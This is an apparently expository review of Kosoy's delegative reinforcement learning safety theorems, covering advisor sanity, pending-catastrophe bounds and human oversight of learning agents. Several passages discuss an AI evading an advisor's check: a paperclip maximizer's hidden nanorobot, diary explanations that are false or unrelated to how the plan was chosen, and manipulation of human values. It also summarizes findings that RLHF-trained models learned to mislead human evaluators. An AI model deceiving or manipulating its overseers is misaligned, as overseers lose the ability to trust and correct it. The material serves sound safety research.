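Now both actions have a probability above zero under both hypotheses, so both pass the check on the first step. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, follows its plan without asking the advisor, and enters the trap with probability 1/2. Its regret is γ/2, the same as if it had no advisor and tossed a coin. Delegating once would have carried a risk of only 1 per cent and would have shown the agent which action was safe.

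The agent's regret is zero only if the advisor never errs. At any higher error rate, even one in a billion, the regret is γ/2. An advisor that errs this rarely would still provide excellent evidence, but the agent never asks for it.

The example shows where the proof relies on the advisor being sane. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because this advisor isn't sane. The proof treats an action as safe if the true advisor might take it, which fails if the advisor might take a fatal action. The agent can't instead judge safety by how often the advisor takes an action, because a sane advisor may waste steps far more often than they take the best action. The agent can distinguish fatal actions from wasteful ones only because a sane advisor takes fatal actions with probability exactly zero.

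One fix is to raise the threshold, so that an action counts as safe only if the advisor would take it at least, say, 5 per cent of the time under every remaining hypothesis. In the example, the agent would then delegate on its first step and enter the trap with a probability of only 1 per cent. This stops the agent from making the advisor's rare mistakes itself, but the advisor can still make them when the agent delegates. Kosoy's bound allows the number of delegations to grow with the horizon, so at a fixed error rate the risk from delegating could keep growing too.

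A human advisor who doesn't know where all the traps are can't be sure of avoiding them. In the comments on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy proposed evaluating the advisor's actions against the advisor's beliefs about the environment rather than the environment itself. The agent would then do as well as the advisor believed possible, and the advisor would consider it the best agent to build. It could still fall into a trap that the advisor didn't know about. The proposal also requires a model in which part of the environment's state is hidden, which goes beyond the theorem's finite MDPs.

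### Why the result does not extend to every environment

When Kosoy published her first theorem for sane advisors, she expected the results to extend to a much larger class of environments than finite MDPs, but not to all environments. On 30 November 2017 she gave a counterexample in the post *Why DRL doesn't work for arbitrary environments* (DRL is delegative reinforcement learning).

The agent has three actions, a, b and c ("commit"). Before the agent commits, it receives no reward, and the environment only counts how often it has taken a and b. If it commits after τ steps, it can earn rewards for about another τ steps, and then never again. In the first environment, the chance of a reward on each of these later steps equals the fraction of earlier steps on which the agent took a, and in the second, the fraction on which it took b.

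The best policy in the first environment is to take a for about 0.69/α steps, which is 693 steps for a horizon of a thousand, and then commit. This gives the best possible utility, about 1/4. Now consider an advisor who knows when to commit but tosses a coin between a and b until then. One wrong choice among the 693 lowers the chance of reward by 1/693 on each of the next 693 steps, so it reduces the total expected reward by one unit, a small loss like that from any other wasted step. The advisor also takes the better action half the time. It therefore meets the intent of the sanity condition, although the definition for MDPs doesn't strictly apply here.

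Before anyone commits, the two environments look identical and the advisor tosses the same coin in both, so Kosoy concludes that the agent cannot tell them apart. If the agent takes a on a fraction f of its steps, it can earn at most about f/4 in the first environment and (1 − f)/4 in the second. Its regrets in the two environments add up to at least 1/4, so in one of them it loses at least half of the best possible utility. The agent can learn from its rewards after committing which action was right, but by then it can no longer change f.

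This environment contains a kind of trap that the safety check can't detect. Committing is irreversible, but the advisor also commits, and does so at the right moment. The damage comes from hundreds of earlier choices, none of them dangerous on its own, so there is no single fatal step that advice could warn the agent about.

A finite MDP could only keep the two counts up to a fixed limit. The theorem would then apply at horizons so much longer than this limit that the few rewards at stake would hardly matter. If the limit grew with the horizon, the loss κ from recoverable errors would grow too, roughly in proportion to 1/α. The factors κ^(1/4) and α^(1/4) in the regret bound would then cancel, so the bound would never become small.

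One could require the advisor to avoid small losses that show up only much later, but Kosoy worried that this might be too demanding. In the comments on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, she suggested assuming instead that, catastrophes aside, the advisor never gets too far from the best course, measured by the time needed to get back. The advisor who tosses coins violates this condition, because after several hundred steps it would take a very long run of correct choices to bring the fraction close to 1. Another participant objected that getting back is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy replied that most actions that look reasonable have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could hold approximately, and the guarantee would be only as accurate as the approximation.

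## Late 2017: what the assumption costs when a catastrophe is pending, and the first relaxation

An agent can avoid the traps described so far by never taking a fatal action. A pending catastrophe is harder to avoid because it can happen while the agent does nothing. Kosoy wrote in October 2017 that she ultimately wanted her theory to cover AI that prevents such catastrophes. Local sanity was an obstacle because it assumes an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe. The definition doesn't mention pending catastrophes, but a short calculation shows what it requires when there is one.

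### Why a pending catastrophe forbids every delay

Suppose a dam above a town has begun to fail. Until someone repairs it, the dam bursts with probability δ = 0.001 each hour. The reward is 1 per hour until the town floods and 0 forever after. Under the best plan, the repair takes 10 hours.

With a very long horizon, the rewards collected during the repair hardly matter, so the utility is roughly the probability that the town survives until the repair is finished. For a repair of k hours, that probability is (1 − δ)^k. A 10-hour repair keeps 99.0 per cent of the value, and an 11-hour repair keeps 98.9 per cent.

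The idle hour at the dam loses about a thousandth of all attainable future value. The exact loss is δ(1 − δ)¹⁰, which doesn't depend on γ, so a longer horizon doesn't reduce it. A locally sane advisor is allowed to waste ordinary steps, because the loss from those vanishes as the horizon grows. But it is never allowed to waste an hour at the dam, which under local sanity is in the same class as walking into a trap.

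This removes all the tolerance that made the condition attractive. An advisor who wastes 98 per cent of their steps can be sane in an ordinary environment. At the dam, the same advisor would need about 500 hours to do 10 hours of work, and the town would have about a 61 per cent chance of surviving. A team of engineers who needed 5,000 hours, or about seven months, would have about a 0.7 per cent chance of saving the town.

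Better engineers might not solve the problem, because local sanity compares the advisor with the best possible policy, even if nobody knows what that policy is. If the 10-hour repair depends on a technique that no engineer has discovered, the agent could still take the actions involved, so the advisor has to follow an equally good sequence without hesitating. The condition would be easy to meet if nothing could save the dam, because every policy would end in a flood, the long-run value of every action would be zero, and the advisor could do anything. It is hard to meet when a solution exists but the advisor can't find it, which is when a more capable agent would be most useful.

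Classifying the failing dam as a corrupt state, where the advisor may do anything, doesn't help. The starting state has to be uncorrupt, and the dam is already failing when the agent starts. Kosoy's proof also replaces corrupt states with an inescapable trap, so the agent could never pass through them to reach a repaired dam.

### Safe, dangerous and corrupt states

In November 2017, Kosoy published a new theorem for pending catastrophes. Her motivating example was an unfriendly AI, which somebody might build at any time until someone prevents it.

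She divides the states of an MDP into three sets. Corrupt states are the same as before. The uncorrupt states are either dangerous, if a catastrophe is pending, or safe, if it is not. A mitigation policy follows two rules:

- In a safe state, it takes only actions that are certain to lead to another safe state.
- In a dangerous state, it takes only actions that cannot lead to a corrupt state.

A mitigation policy can do anything in corrupt states. Kosoy calls it "proper" if it also reaches a safe state with probability 1 from every dangerous state. The mitigation time τ is the expected number of steps to reach a safe state. In the dam example, τ is 10.

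"Safe" has a technical meaning here that can mislead. In Kosoy's example, the state after a catastrophe is in the safe set because no catastrophe is pending any longer. A flooded town is safe in this sense, and it is a terrible outcome only because its reward is zero.

A real dam can burst during any hour of the repair, and the flood might sweep away the instruments that measure reward, so perhaps no policy can rule out corruption completely. Kosoy therefore applies the rules to a tame copy of the environment, in which the random catastrophe never happens. She calls this copy a δ-perturbation. It has the same states, actions and rewards as the real environment, and the same transition probabilities in safe and corrupt states. In dangerous states, for every action,

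real probabilities = (1 − δ) × tame probabilities + δ × any probabilities whatsoever

So on each dangerous step, the real environment behaves like the tame copy with probability 1 − δ. Otherwise anything can happen, including a flood or a move into a corrupt state.

Kosoy treats the advisor the same way, comparing the real advisor with a careful one. The two act alike in safe and corrupt states. In dangerous states, the real advisor acts like the careful one with probability 1 − δ and arbitrarily otherwise.

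### What the advisor may now get wrong

Kosoy calls the new condition local (ε, δ)-sanity. It holds if there are a tame copy of the environment, a careful version of the advisor and a deterministic reference policy π* such that

1. π* is optimal in the real environment at the given discount rate, and is a proper mitigation policy in the tame copy.
2. The careful advisor follows a mitigation policy in the tame copy.
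3. In uncorrupt states, the careful advisor never takes an action that would lose long-run value in the tame copy if π* took over afterwards.
4. In every uncorrupt state, the careful advisor takes the action that π* would take with probability greater than ε.

For the third condition, Kosoy changes how she scores the tame copy. Dangerous and corrupt states count as 0, and a safe state with reward R counts as (1 + R)/2, so reaching any safe state is better than staying in danger forever.

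The new condition allows idle hours. In the tame copy the dam never bursts by itself, so an engineer who does nothing for an hour leaves it as repairable as before. If π* then takes over, it reaches the same safe state one hour later and loses no long-run value. The engineers who need 5,000 hours can satisfy the condition, although they would almost certainly fail to save the town.

Advisors can also make some serious mistakes. With δ = 0.001, an engineer may do something arbitrary, such as opening the wrong sluice or disabling the gauges, in one hour out of a thousand on average. The October definition disqualified any advisor who could make even one such mistake.

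The definition uses the same δ for the advisor's slips and for the catastrophe. If the engineers slip more often than the dam threatens to burst, δ must be at least their error rate. Any guarantee that requires rare catastrophes therefore requires equally rare slips.

The first condition excludes some environments in which it is better to leave the danger alone. Suppose the only way to end the danger is to drain the reservoir, which would cut the reward from 1 to one half forever. An agent that never drains it gets a utility of about α/(α + δ). If δ is ten times α, this utility is 0.09, and draining is better. But if δ is a tenth of α, the dam will probably outlast the agent's horizon, and leaving it alone is worth 0.91. The optimal policy then never reaches a safe state, so the theorem doesn't apply.

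Most of the other assumptions are unchanged. There is still a finite list of N hypotheses, which agree about reward in uncorrupt states. In safe states, the advisor still must never take an action that loses long-run value or might lead back into danger, and the permitted slip rate there is zero. Kosoy also keeps the safe part of each environment fixed while the horizon and the dangerous part vary.

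### The theorem and where its terms come from

Under these conditions, Kosoy proves that a delegating agent has regret, compared with the optimal policy, of at most a constant times

max(δ/α, 1) × (τα)^(1/4) + τδ

whichever hypothesis is true. She considers the most interesting case to be the one where catastrophes usually strike well within the horizon, so that δ is much larger than α, and where mitigation takes only a small part of the horizon, so that τα is much smaller than 1. The bound then simplifies to

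δ τ^(1/4) α^(−3/4)

The proof reuses the delegating algorithm from her earlier theorem. In the tame copy, the careful advisor's idle steps lose little reward, so the algorithm can learn there with regret of order (τα)^(1/4) compared with π*. But this result alone does not ensure that the agent repairs the dam. The tame dam never bursts and every hour gives a reward of 1 whether or not anybody works on it, so an agent could ignore the dam forever and have no regret.

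Kosoy gives the agent a reason to hurry by changing the rewards. She makes two versions of each tame copy, so the agent works with 2N hypotheses. Both versions halve the reward in dangerous states and replace corrupt states with a trap that gives no reward. In one version, called the urgent version here, every safe state gives a reward of 1. In the other, safe states give half their real reward.

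The agent can't tell the two versions apart until it reaches safety, so until then its behavior has to work for both. The urgent version penalizes delay, because each extra step in danger loses the agent at least half a unit of reward. By itself, though, it would also reward the agent for destroying the dam, since a flooded town is formally safe and the danger would be over. The other version prevents this because it gives no reward for a flooded town. It also determines how the agent should behave after the repair, when different safe states have different real rewards.

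The bound on regret in the urgent version limits how long the agent can stay in danger. An extra dangerous step reduces utility by about α/2, so an agent with regret of order (τα)^(1/4) can spend roughly

τ + (τα)^(1/4)/α

steps in danger, again leaving out constants. On each of these steps, the real environment or the real advisor departs from its tame counterpart with a probability of at most about 2δ. Multiplying the number of steps by δ gives the risk that something goes wrong before the agent reaches safety, which is of order

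τδ + (δ/α)(τα)^(1/4)

The first part is the risk during the repair, which even the optimal policy runs. The second comes from the agent's slower progress while it learns. Adding the ordinary learning regret of (τα)^(1/4) gives Kosoy's full bound.

The agent's hypotheses describe only worlds altered to be tame, so it plans as if the dam could never burst by itself. If the dam does burst, the proof counts the remaining value as lost. The agent doesn't need a good model of the catastrophe or its aftermath, provided it reaches safety soon enough.

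### Searching for a plan that the advisor can recognize

Kosoy illustrates the theorem with a problem in which the agent must find a secret plan, represented by a string of n binary digits. It starts with an empty string. On each step it can add a 0, add a 1 or delete the last digit, and each of these steps carries a probability δ of catastrophe. Once the string has n digits, adding another digit carries out the plan. The right plan ends the danger for good, and any other plan causes a catastrophe immediately. The reward is 1 on every step until a catastrophe and 0 afterwards.

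The advisor can recognize the right plan but doesn't know where to look for it. While the string is incomplete, the advisor adds a 0, adds a 1 or deletes a digit with equal probability. When the string is the complete right plan, they carry it out with probability ε and otherwise delete the last digit. When it is a complete wrong plan, they nearly always delete a digit, but carry it out by mistake with probability δ.

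An advisor working alone has to find one string among 2ⁿ by chance. With n = 40, there are about 1.1 trillion strings. Kosoy lets δ, the probability of catastrophe at each step, shrink in proportion to n⁻⁵. If δ is exactly n⁻⁵, a catastrophe happens on average once in about 100 million steps, so a trillion-step search lasts about 10,000 times as long as the average wait for a catastrophe. The search time doubles each time n increases by 1, while δ shrinks far more slowly, so the probability that the advisor ends in catastrophe approaches 1 as n grows.

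The agent does much better because it has a list of N candidates for the right plan, one for each hypothesis. It can write out a candidate without help, since under every hypothesis the advisor might add either digit to an incomplete string. But carrying out the plan fails the safety check, because a careful advisor would never do so if another candidate were the right one, so the agent delegates. The advisor then either carries out the plan or deletes a digit. If the plan is right, the advisor will eventually carry it out, so repeated refusals are evidence that it is wrong.

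Kosoy lets α shrink in proportion to n⁻⁶, and τ is of order n. Her simplified bound becomes

n⁻⁵ × n^(1/4) × (n⁻⁶)^(−3/4) = n^(−1/4)

Catastrophes here usually happen early in the horizon and destroy almost all the value, so the agent's probability of catastrophe is also of order n^(−1/4). This probability goes to zero as n grows, while the advisor's goes to 1. For the optimal policy, which writes out the right plan and immediately executes it, the probability is of order n⁻⁴.

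This shows, as Kosoy intended, that an agent can learn from an advisor to prevent a catastrophe the advisor would almost certainly fail to prevent. But n^(−1/4) falls slowly as n grows. If we set the unknown constant to 1, the bound on the probability of catastrophe is 40 per cent at n = 40, and halving it requires a plan 16 times as long. A bound of 10 per cent requires n = 10,000 and a horizon of 10²⁴ steps, and a bound of 1 per cent requires a horizon of 10⁴⁸ steps.

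An agent designed for this one problem could do far better, which suggests that the bound is loose. Suppose n is 40, ε is 0.1 and there are ten candidates. The agent writes out each candidate in turn and asks the advisor about it up to 50 times, replacing the deleted digit after each refusal. The chance that the advisor would refuse the right plan 50 times in a row is only about 0.5%, and the agent could then go through the list again. One pass takes at most about 1,800 steps. If a catastrophe is due once in 100 million steps and the advisor slips equally rarely, the total risk is about 2 in 100,000. The general theorem has to cover many other environments, but Kosoy gives no lower bound showing that an agent must do as badly as n^(−1/4) in any of them.

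The short list of candidates matters much more than the looseness of the bound. If any of the 2⁴⁰ strings could be the right plan, the agent would have to write out hundreds of billions of them and ask about each, and it would do no better than the advisor. Kosoy's theorem excludes this case by keeping N fixed while n grows. The agent's advantage in the example comes from knowing in advance that the solution is one of a few possibilities. The theorem shows how the agent can use the advisor to choose among them safely, but not how it could obtain such a list for a real catastrophe. Kosoy expected the result to extend to infinite lists of hypotheses with different prior probabilities, with a bound that depends on the prior probability of the true environment, but she left out the details.

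She also compared the example to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents, which choose actions according to how highly an overseer would rate them. The string is like a plan that the agent submits for approval. In Kosoy's version, though, the agent seeks approval only because this helps it maximize long-run reward.

### How rare the catastrophe has to be

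With the constant set to 1, Kosoy's simplified bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only if

δ < α^(3/4) τ^(−1/4)

In the case she considers most interesting, δ is also larger than α. The catastrophe must therefore be frequent enough to matter within the horizon, but rare enough that the agent has time to learn. With α = 10⁻¹², which corresponds to a horizon of a trillion steps, the limits are as follows.

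| Mitigation time τ | Bound below 1 requires δ below | Bound below 0.1 requires δ below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10,000 steps | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 100 million steps | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹² |

In the last row, a bound of 0.1 would require δ to be below α, so no δ in the interesting range is small enough.

If each step in the middle row takes one second, the horizon is about 32,000 years and the best plan ends the danger in under three hours. But the proof can show only that the agent will leave the danger within about 10¹⁰ steps, or about 300 years, which is a million times longer than the best plan takes. The bound is therefore informative only if the catastrophe strikes less than once in about 300 years on average and the advisor makes fewer than one dangerous slip in 300 years of continuous work. To bring the bound down to 0.1, both intervals must be over 3,000 years.

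The failing dam is outside this range for any long horizon. With δ = 0.001 and τ = 10, the full bound is lowest, at about 0.33, when the horizon is about 1,000 hours. It exceeds 1 beyond about 4,600 hours, or a little over six months, so the town's engineers could satisfy the new condition on the advisor and still get no guarantee about the following year.

A longer horizon can make this guarantee worse, whereas in most learning theorems it improves the guarantee because the agent has more time to benefit from what it learns. As α falls, the loss from one extra step in danger shrinks, so the same algorithm may spend more steps there, but the dam's chance of bursting in each hour stays the same. If δ stays fixed and α goes to zero, the bound grows without limit. Kosoy's guarantee approaches optimal performance only along a sequence of environments in which the catastrophe becomes rarer as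 the horizon grows. In her example, δ had to shrink faster than n^(−4.75). If she had set δ to n⁻⁴, the bound would have grown with n, even though the optimal policy's risk would still have gone to zero.

All these figures use 1 for the constant. Kosoy does not calculate its actual value, which depends on ε, the number of hypotheses and the safe parts of the environments. A larger constant would narrow the range further, though a proof with a tighter bound could widen it.

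### After the danger is over

In safe states, the advisor still has to avoid every loss of long-run value. Kosoy considered this assumption reasonably realistic. She took it to mean roughly that the agent can rearrange the world in a way the advisor would endorse, while destroying little value, and that afterwards no catastrophe is pending that the agent could prevent but the advisor could not. The advisor must be able to maintain this state but doesn't need to be able to bring it about.

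For the dam this seems plausible, since engineers who can't repair it in time may still be able to maintain it once it is sound. But the defence depends on how much the agent has to fix first. If a second dam is failing further up the valley, the world is still dangerous after the first repair. The agent has to keep working until it has dealt with every threat that the advisor couldn't handle, including threats that might arise later in the horizon. For a horizon of thousands of years, this might mean reorganizing much of the world, which would make the mitigation time τ long.

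Kosoy also describes an extreme way to meet the condition. The agent could create other agents in the environment and then destroy itself. Its actions would then have no effect, so every policy would be optimal and any advisor would count as sane. But this only moves the difficulty to an earlier stage. The agent's hypotheses would have to predict what its successors will do over the rest of the horizon, and the advisor would have to avoid creating bad successors while the world was still dangerous. The advisor could create them only by a slip, with a probability of at most δ, and the bound is informative only when δ is tiny.

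If the advisor's actions still matter in safe states, the old objection to perfect safety applies there in full. Kosoy's condition would then allow the most mistakes during the emergency and none afterwards, even though the safe period may be far longer.

Her word "endorsed" also corresponds to a substantial requirement in the definition, that the advisor take the next step of the optimal plan with probability greater than ε in every uncorrupt state, including the dangerous ones. This is easy in the search for a secret plan, because each step adds or deletes a single digit. But the real repair might include a step that looks like sabotage to anyone who doesn't understand the rest of the plan, such as cutting into a sound part of the dam. Engineers who would never take that step don't satisfy the condition, however careful they are, and the agent could not learn that the step was safe by watching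 them.

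## From 2018: does a human advisor stay reliable beside the AI?

Kosoy's theorems assume the advisor follows a fixed policy π(a | h), the probability of each action a after any history h. The advisor has to act sanely even when most of that history consists of the agent's own actions. A person may find this much harder than acting sanely alone, because they have to continue from whatever the agent has built so far and may not know why the agent built it. From 2018, readers of Kosoy's work asked whether anybody could do this reliably. Others asked whether an AI might make its advisor less reliable just by working beside them.

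### Taking over a plan from the middle

When Kosoy set out a broader research agenda in 2018, a reader asked why it assumed an advisor who can avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes take optimal ones. To know which actions are catastrophic, the advisor would need to understand much about how the AI makes decisions, including its model of the world. The reader wondered whether Kosoy was counting on a very transparent AI, or on a bootstrapping process such as Christiano's ALBA, in which people use each AI system to help train a slightly more capable one.

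Kosoy restated the objection as a problem about memory. A person's next action depends on both what they see and what they have been thinking. Theorists usually write the policy as a function of the history alone, which is legitimate in principle because the history determines how probable each train of thought is. But computing those probabilities may take far more computation than anyone has.

For example, suppose an engineer spends a week on calculations and then sets a valve to 40 per cent. The plant's log records only the setting. Someone with unlimited computing power could consider every calculation that might have led to it and continue from the most likely ones. A colleague who takes over can't do this, and might open the valve further because 40 per cent looks too low.

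Kosoy concluded that an advisor who is sane when left alone might not be sane when working with the AI, even if the AI behaved exactly as the advisor would have. An AI that perfectly imitated the engineer would set the valve correctly, but the engineer would then take over without knowing why the valve was at 40 per cent.

The reader thought that this captured only part of the objection, because an AI also changes the environment in ways the advisor wouldn't. An advisor who doesn't know how nuclear reactors work can't be expected to act sanely in the middle of the AI's project to build one. The engineer with the valve could have followed the missing calculations if someone had written them down, but the reactor's advisor might read the complete plans and still not know which control to touch.

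The delegating algorithm may not prevent this, even though the agent acts alone only when the advisor might have taken the same action. An advisor who knows nothing about reactors would never start one, but pouring concrete and fitting pipes are ordinary steps, and each could pass the check. The agent then delegates when its remaining hypotheses disagree about whether the advisor would take the next step, which may well be the first step peculiar to reactors. An advisor with even a small chance of a fatal mistake at each such step will probably make one if the project is long enough.

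None of this contradicts Kosoy's theorems, which require the advisor to be sane after every history, including those that lead to a half-built reactor. She also assumes, in her search for a secret plan, that the advisor can recognize the right plan without having written any of it. A 2026 model makes handovers from agent to advisor explicit by having the advisor inherit the agent's past actions.

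### The diary

Kosoy considered the problem real and proposed that the advisor keep a "diary", a written record of as much of their reasoning as possible. The diary would be part of the environment, so the agent could read it and write in it. Its entries would become part of the history that the advisor sees when taking over.

The agent would learn to keep up the diary without a separate instruction. When it delegates, it sees the advisor write an explanation and then act on it, and it learns that this advisor doesn't take certain actions without explaining them first. If the agent tries to install a reactor component without writing anything, the action fails the safety check, because the advisor would never do that. The agent therefore explains itself for the same reason it avoids traps. Kosoy described this as emulating a best-case version of the advisor.

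She suggested two additions to the agent's prior beliefs. One was the rules for operating the diary, so that the agent didn't have to discover them. The other was a "cheap talk" assumption that writing in the diary has no side effects on the world.

The reader replied that an AI which writes out its reactor plan in a diary is essentially a transparent AI, and that they had asked about transparency at the start. Kosoy agreed, but found it interesting that transparency would follow from delegative reinforcement learning and the fairly mild assumption that there is a diary, so nobody would have to add it by hand using unrelated techniques. The advisor wouldn't build a reactor without seeing an explanation of reactors, so the AI wouldn't either.

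This answer gives the agent a reason to write an explanation, but doesn't ensure that the explanation is true. The safety check tests whether the advisor might have written the entry. People sometimes write sincere but wrong explanations, so a wrong one can pass. An explanation can also pass if it has nothing to do with how the agent chose its plan. For example, an agent that searches through millions of designs could explain its choice the way an engineer would.

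The check becomes even weaker if the agent writes one letter at a time. An advisor who makes typing errors might add any letter to an unfinished sentence. Every letter would then pass the check, so the agent could write any text, just as it could write any string of digits in the search for a secret plan. This does no harm if the cheap-talk assumption holds, because no text could then reduce long-run value. But the diary exists to influence what the advisor does next, so the assumption has to mean that an entry can inform the advisor but never mislead or manipulate them, which is close to what the diary was meant to achieve.

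The check would be stricter if it treated a whole explanation as a single action, but an advisor who doesn't understand reactors couldn't have written a correct explanation of one. The explanation would fail the check, and the agent would delegate to an advisor who doesn't know what to write. Perhaps the best-case advisor is someone who has had years to study the subject, and the agent could explain it as a textbook does, in steps that a student might have worked out alone. The agent would then need to predict what the advisor would write after years of study, though it has only seen what they write now.

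Writing also takes time, which matters when a catastrophe is pending. If the engineers at the failing dam need 10 more hours of explanation before they can safely take over, the town's chance of survival falls from 99.0 to 98.0 per cent. The explanation is probably worth that extra risk at the dam, but a plan that takes years to explain would add far more risk.

Kosoy hoped to turn the idea into a formal analysis. In the exchange itself, she did not define a faithful diary, specify how the advisor must respond to entries, or prove that an advisor who is sane alone is also sane beside an agent that keeps such a diary. The diary is a plausible remedy for the engineer's missing calculations, because both parties could understand the record if they had it, but it leaves most of the difficulty in the reactor example unresolved.

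Another reader raised the difficulty using the example of an AI that has learned its goal is to maximize paperclips. The AI builds a complicated gadget, and the advisor doesn't realize it is a self-replicating nanorobot that will turn atoms into paperclips. The reader called this a "nearest unblocked strategy", meaning that an AI kept from one harmful plan may find a similar one that nobody thought to rule out. They also doubted that the algorithm offers more safety than a human reviewer would, and suspected that the main difficulty is finding the right hypotheses.

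Delegation differs from review because people approve many things that they would never have made. A reviewer might approve the gadget after seeing nothing wrong with it. The delegating agent has to ask whether the advisor would have built it, and the advisor probably wouldn't have. But if the agent asks about one screw at a time, the advisor may be willing to tighten each of them. Kosoy's condition excludes that case by requiring that the advisor never tighten the fatal screw, even if they don't know what it does.

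### Could the AI corrupt its advisor?

In the reactor example, the advisor has sound judgement but lacks information. The computer engineer Wei Dai worried that AI could damage the judgement itself. His December 2018 post, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, warns that an AI trying to help might corrupt human values by accident, and that other AIs might corrupt them deliberately.

Machine learning systems may fail in circumstances that differ from those they were trained in, and people can often find adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make a system go wrong. Dai saw no reason why human values should be free of similar faults. An AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. It could offer them something far more addictive than a video game. It could also search, at their request, for the moral argument they find most convincing,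 and return one that is extremely persuasive but false.

Kosoy commented that she hadn't ignored this. She agreed that people might have critical failures of judgement in situations they can't comprehend, and counted such situations as a special case of corrupt states. She added that much more work remained.

Counting these states as corrupt gives the agent a reason to avoid them. By Kosoy's argument, if the advisor never enters an incomprehensible state, the agent learns not to enter one either. But the advisor has to avoid such states without help. People take up addictive games of their own accord, and an advisor who might do so is already not locally sane.

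Dai also thought that the comprehensible region might be small. He had once assumed that people behave badly only in rare cases, like a program with a few bugs. By 2018 he suspected that they behave sensibly only in a small region that is hard to define, with bad behaviour all around it. The smaller the region, the less likely it is that the agent can do as well as possible without leaving it, as local sanity requires. Suppose the best future within it is worth 0.6 and the best future outside it is worth 0.9. The theorem then doesn't apply, and an agent that stays inside can't reach more than 0.6 however well it learns. (Kosoy hoped in any case to replace the sharp line around corrupt states with a continuous measure.)

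One commenter thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is beyond their competence. They said explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But he said both can be wrong in the same direction, or people can be so confident in one that they disregard the other. He cited Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases in which humans had defeated this check in other people, and he expected it to do worse against a more powerful optimizer.

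Another commenter asked why an AI that shared Dai's values and was much cleverer than him wouldn't see the danger and avoid it. Dai replied that such an AI would face many choices it couldn't settle alone, and it might not know how to ask him about them without risking corrupting him. If it was very cautious, it could be paralysed or have to settle for poor options that seemed safe, and if it wasn't cautious enough, it might corrupt him despite trying hard not to.

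In Kosoy's algorithm, the agent asks the advisor when it doesn't know whether any other action is safe. If a question can corrupt the advisor, the agent may have no safe action left. A participant in a related discussion proposed that a powerful AI should never ask a human arbitrary questions. Instead, it should break each one into smaller questions that the human can handle safely, and infer from the answers what the human would have said about the original. The AI could still corrupt the human if it chose the smaller questions badly, or get the human's view wrong if it inferred badly from the answers. It would also need to know beforehand which questions were safe, which is the kind of knowledge it was supposed to get from the advisor.

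Deliberate corruption is harder to resist because, as Dai argued, attack is easier than defence. An AI that wants to change someone's values can check whether it has succeeded from what the person now says or does. Nobody has an equally clear test for telling manipulation from useful information. A person could refuse all outside messages, but they would then learn nothing from anybody, which Dai thought would badly harm their moral development.

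Some commenters did not dispute these concerns and disagreed only about who should work on them and when. One, who was developing a different approach to alignment, accepted that people behave badly on some inputs and that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating values. He supported work on the problem but thought his own effort was better spent on making AI systems try to do what their operators want. Another suggested that researchers who improve safety in step with capabilities could leave the problem for later. Dai replied that these researchers should at least acknowledge that someone would have to solve it.

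### Corruption by cosmic rays

Michael Cohen's *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* uses cosmic rays as an example of corruption that nobody intends and no choice of action can prevent. Cohen imagines an agent that has solved the hard part of learning human values, which is knowing exactly which observations count as evidence of what people would want on reflection. Since the agent can learn almost any set of values, there must be some sequence of observations that would convince it that every human was better off dead. There is a tiny probability that cosmic rays will flip every bit needed to write that sequence into its memory.

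If the sequence requires 1,000 particular flips and each has a chance of one in ten billion, the chance of all of them is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Cohen was willing to accept this risk. He expected the agent to be safe in the long run because the proportion of flipped bits would settle at a low rate that a competent learner could allow for. He asked what designers should try to prove if certainty is impossible.

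One commenter suggested a "probably approximately correct" bound, which would show that after a given time the agent's behaviour is within a chosen distance of the best, except with a small probability. Kosoy pointed out that her guarantees already hold over finite horizons. A third commenter doubted that the same false evidence would mislead the agent forever, because an agent that has seen more data should need more evidence to change its beliefs.

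Taken literally, though, Kosoy's definition of local sanity rules out every advisor if a cosmic ray can corrupt the agent's inputs on any step, because every action might then lead to a corrupt state. This is easy to fix when the chance of corruption is the same whatever anyone does. If that chance is c per step, then over a horizon of 1/α steps the real environment diverges from a copy without cosmic rays with probability at most about c/α, so the agent's regret grows by an amount of that order. With c at one in a trillion and a horizon of a million steps, this is about one in a million.

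The repair fails for the dangers that Dai described, because their probability depends on what the agent does. The agent's actions don't affect how often cosmic rays strike, but an agent that writes to its advisor thousands of times may find, by accident or by experiment, the kind of message that makes the advisor unreliable.

### Experiments with human supervisors

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a person could keep a learning agent from making even one catastrophic mistake. Their agents were model-free, so they learned which actions pay off without building a model to predict the consequences. Such an agent can learn that an action is catastrophic only by trying it. The researchers therefore had a human watch an agent play Atari games for four hours, ready to step in before a catastrophic action took effect. They used the record of these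 interventions to train a second program, a blocker, to make the same decisions after the human had left.

When the catastrophes were simple, this prevented all of them without affecting how well the agent learned. An ordinary reinforcement learner failed because of catastrophic forgetting, in which neural networks lose what they learned earlier as they learn new things. Such an agent can learn to avoid a catastrophe, go a long time without seeing one, and then try the catastrophic action again. A blocker helps because it stays in place after the agent has forgotten.

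Saunders and colleagues calculated that their method would need an infeasible amount of human labour in harder environments. For example, if an agent needs 100 million supervised steps and a person can check ten per second, the job takes about 2,800 hours, or nearly a year of daily eight-hour shifts. A trained blocker saves this labour but introduces a small error rate. If it misses one catastrophic action in 10,000 and the agent attempts a million, about a hundred will succeed.

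The experiment supports the advisor assumption in the most favourable case, where a person knows what a disaster looks like and can see it coming on a screen. It gives no reason to expect the same success from a supervisor who doesn't understand what the agent is building.

Language models let researchers study supervisors who can't easily tell whether the work is good. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues studied how this training affects human evaluators on two tasks, answering questions and writing programs. They concluded that the imperfect training reward leads the model to exploit human weaknesses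 and persuade evaluators even when it is wrong.

They trained the model again with a perfect reward to find out whether the original reward had caused the problem. On the question task, the model received a reward only if its answer was correct, and on the programming task only if its program passed every test. The model became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question task, the model had learned to give the right answer without learning to explain it, and evaluators who found the explanations unconvincing tended to mark themselves as unsure.

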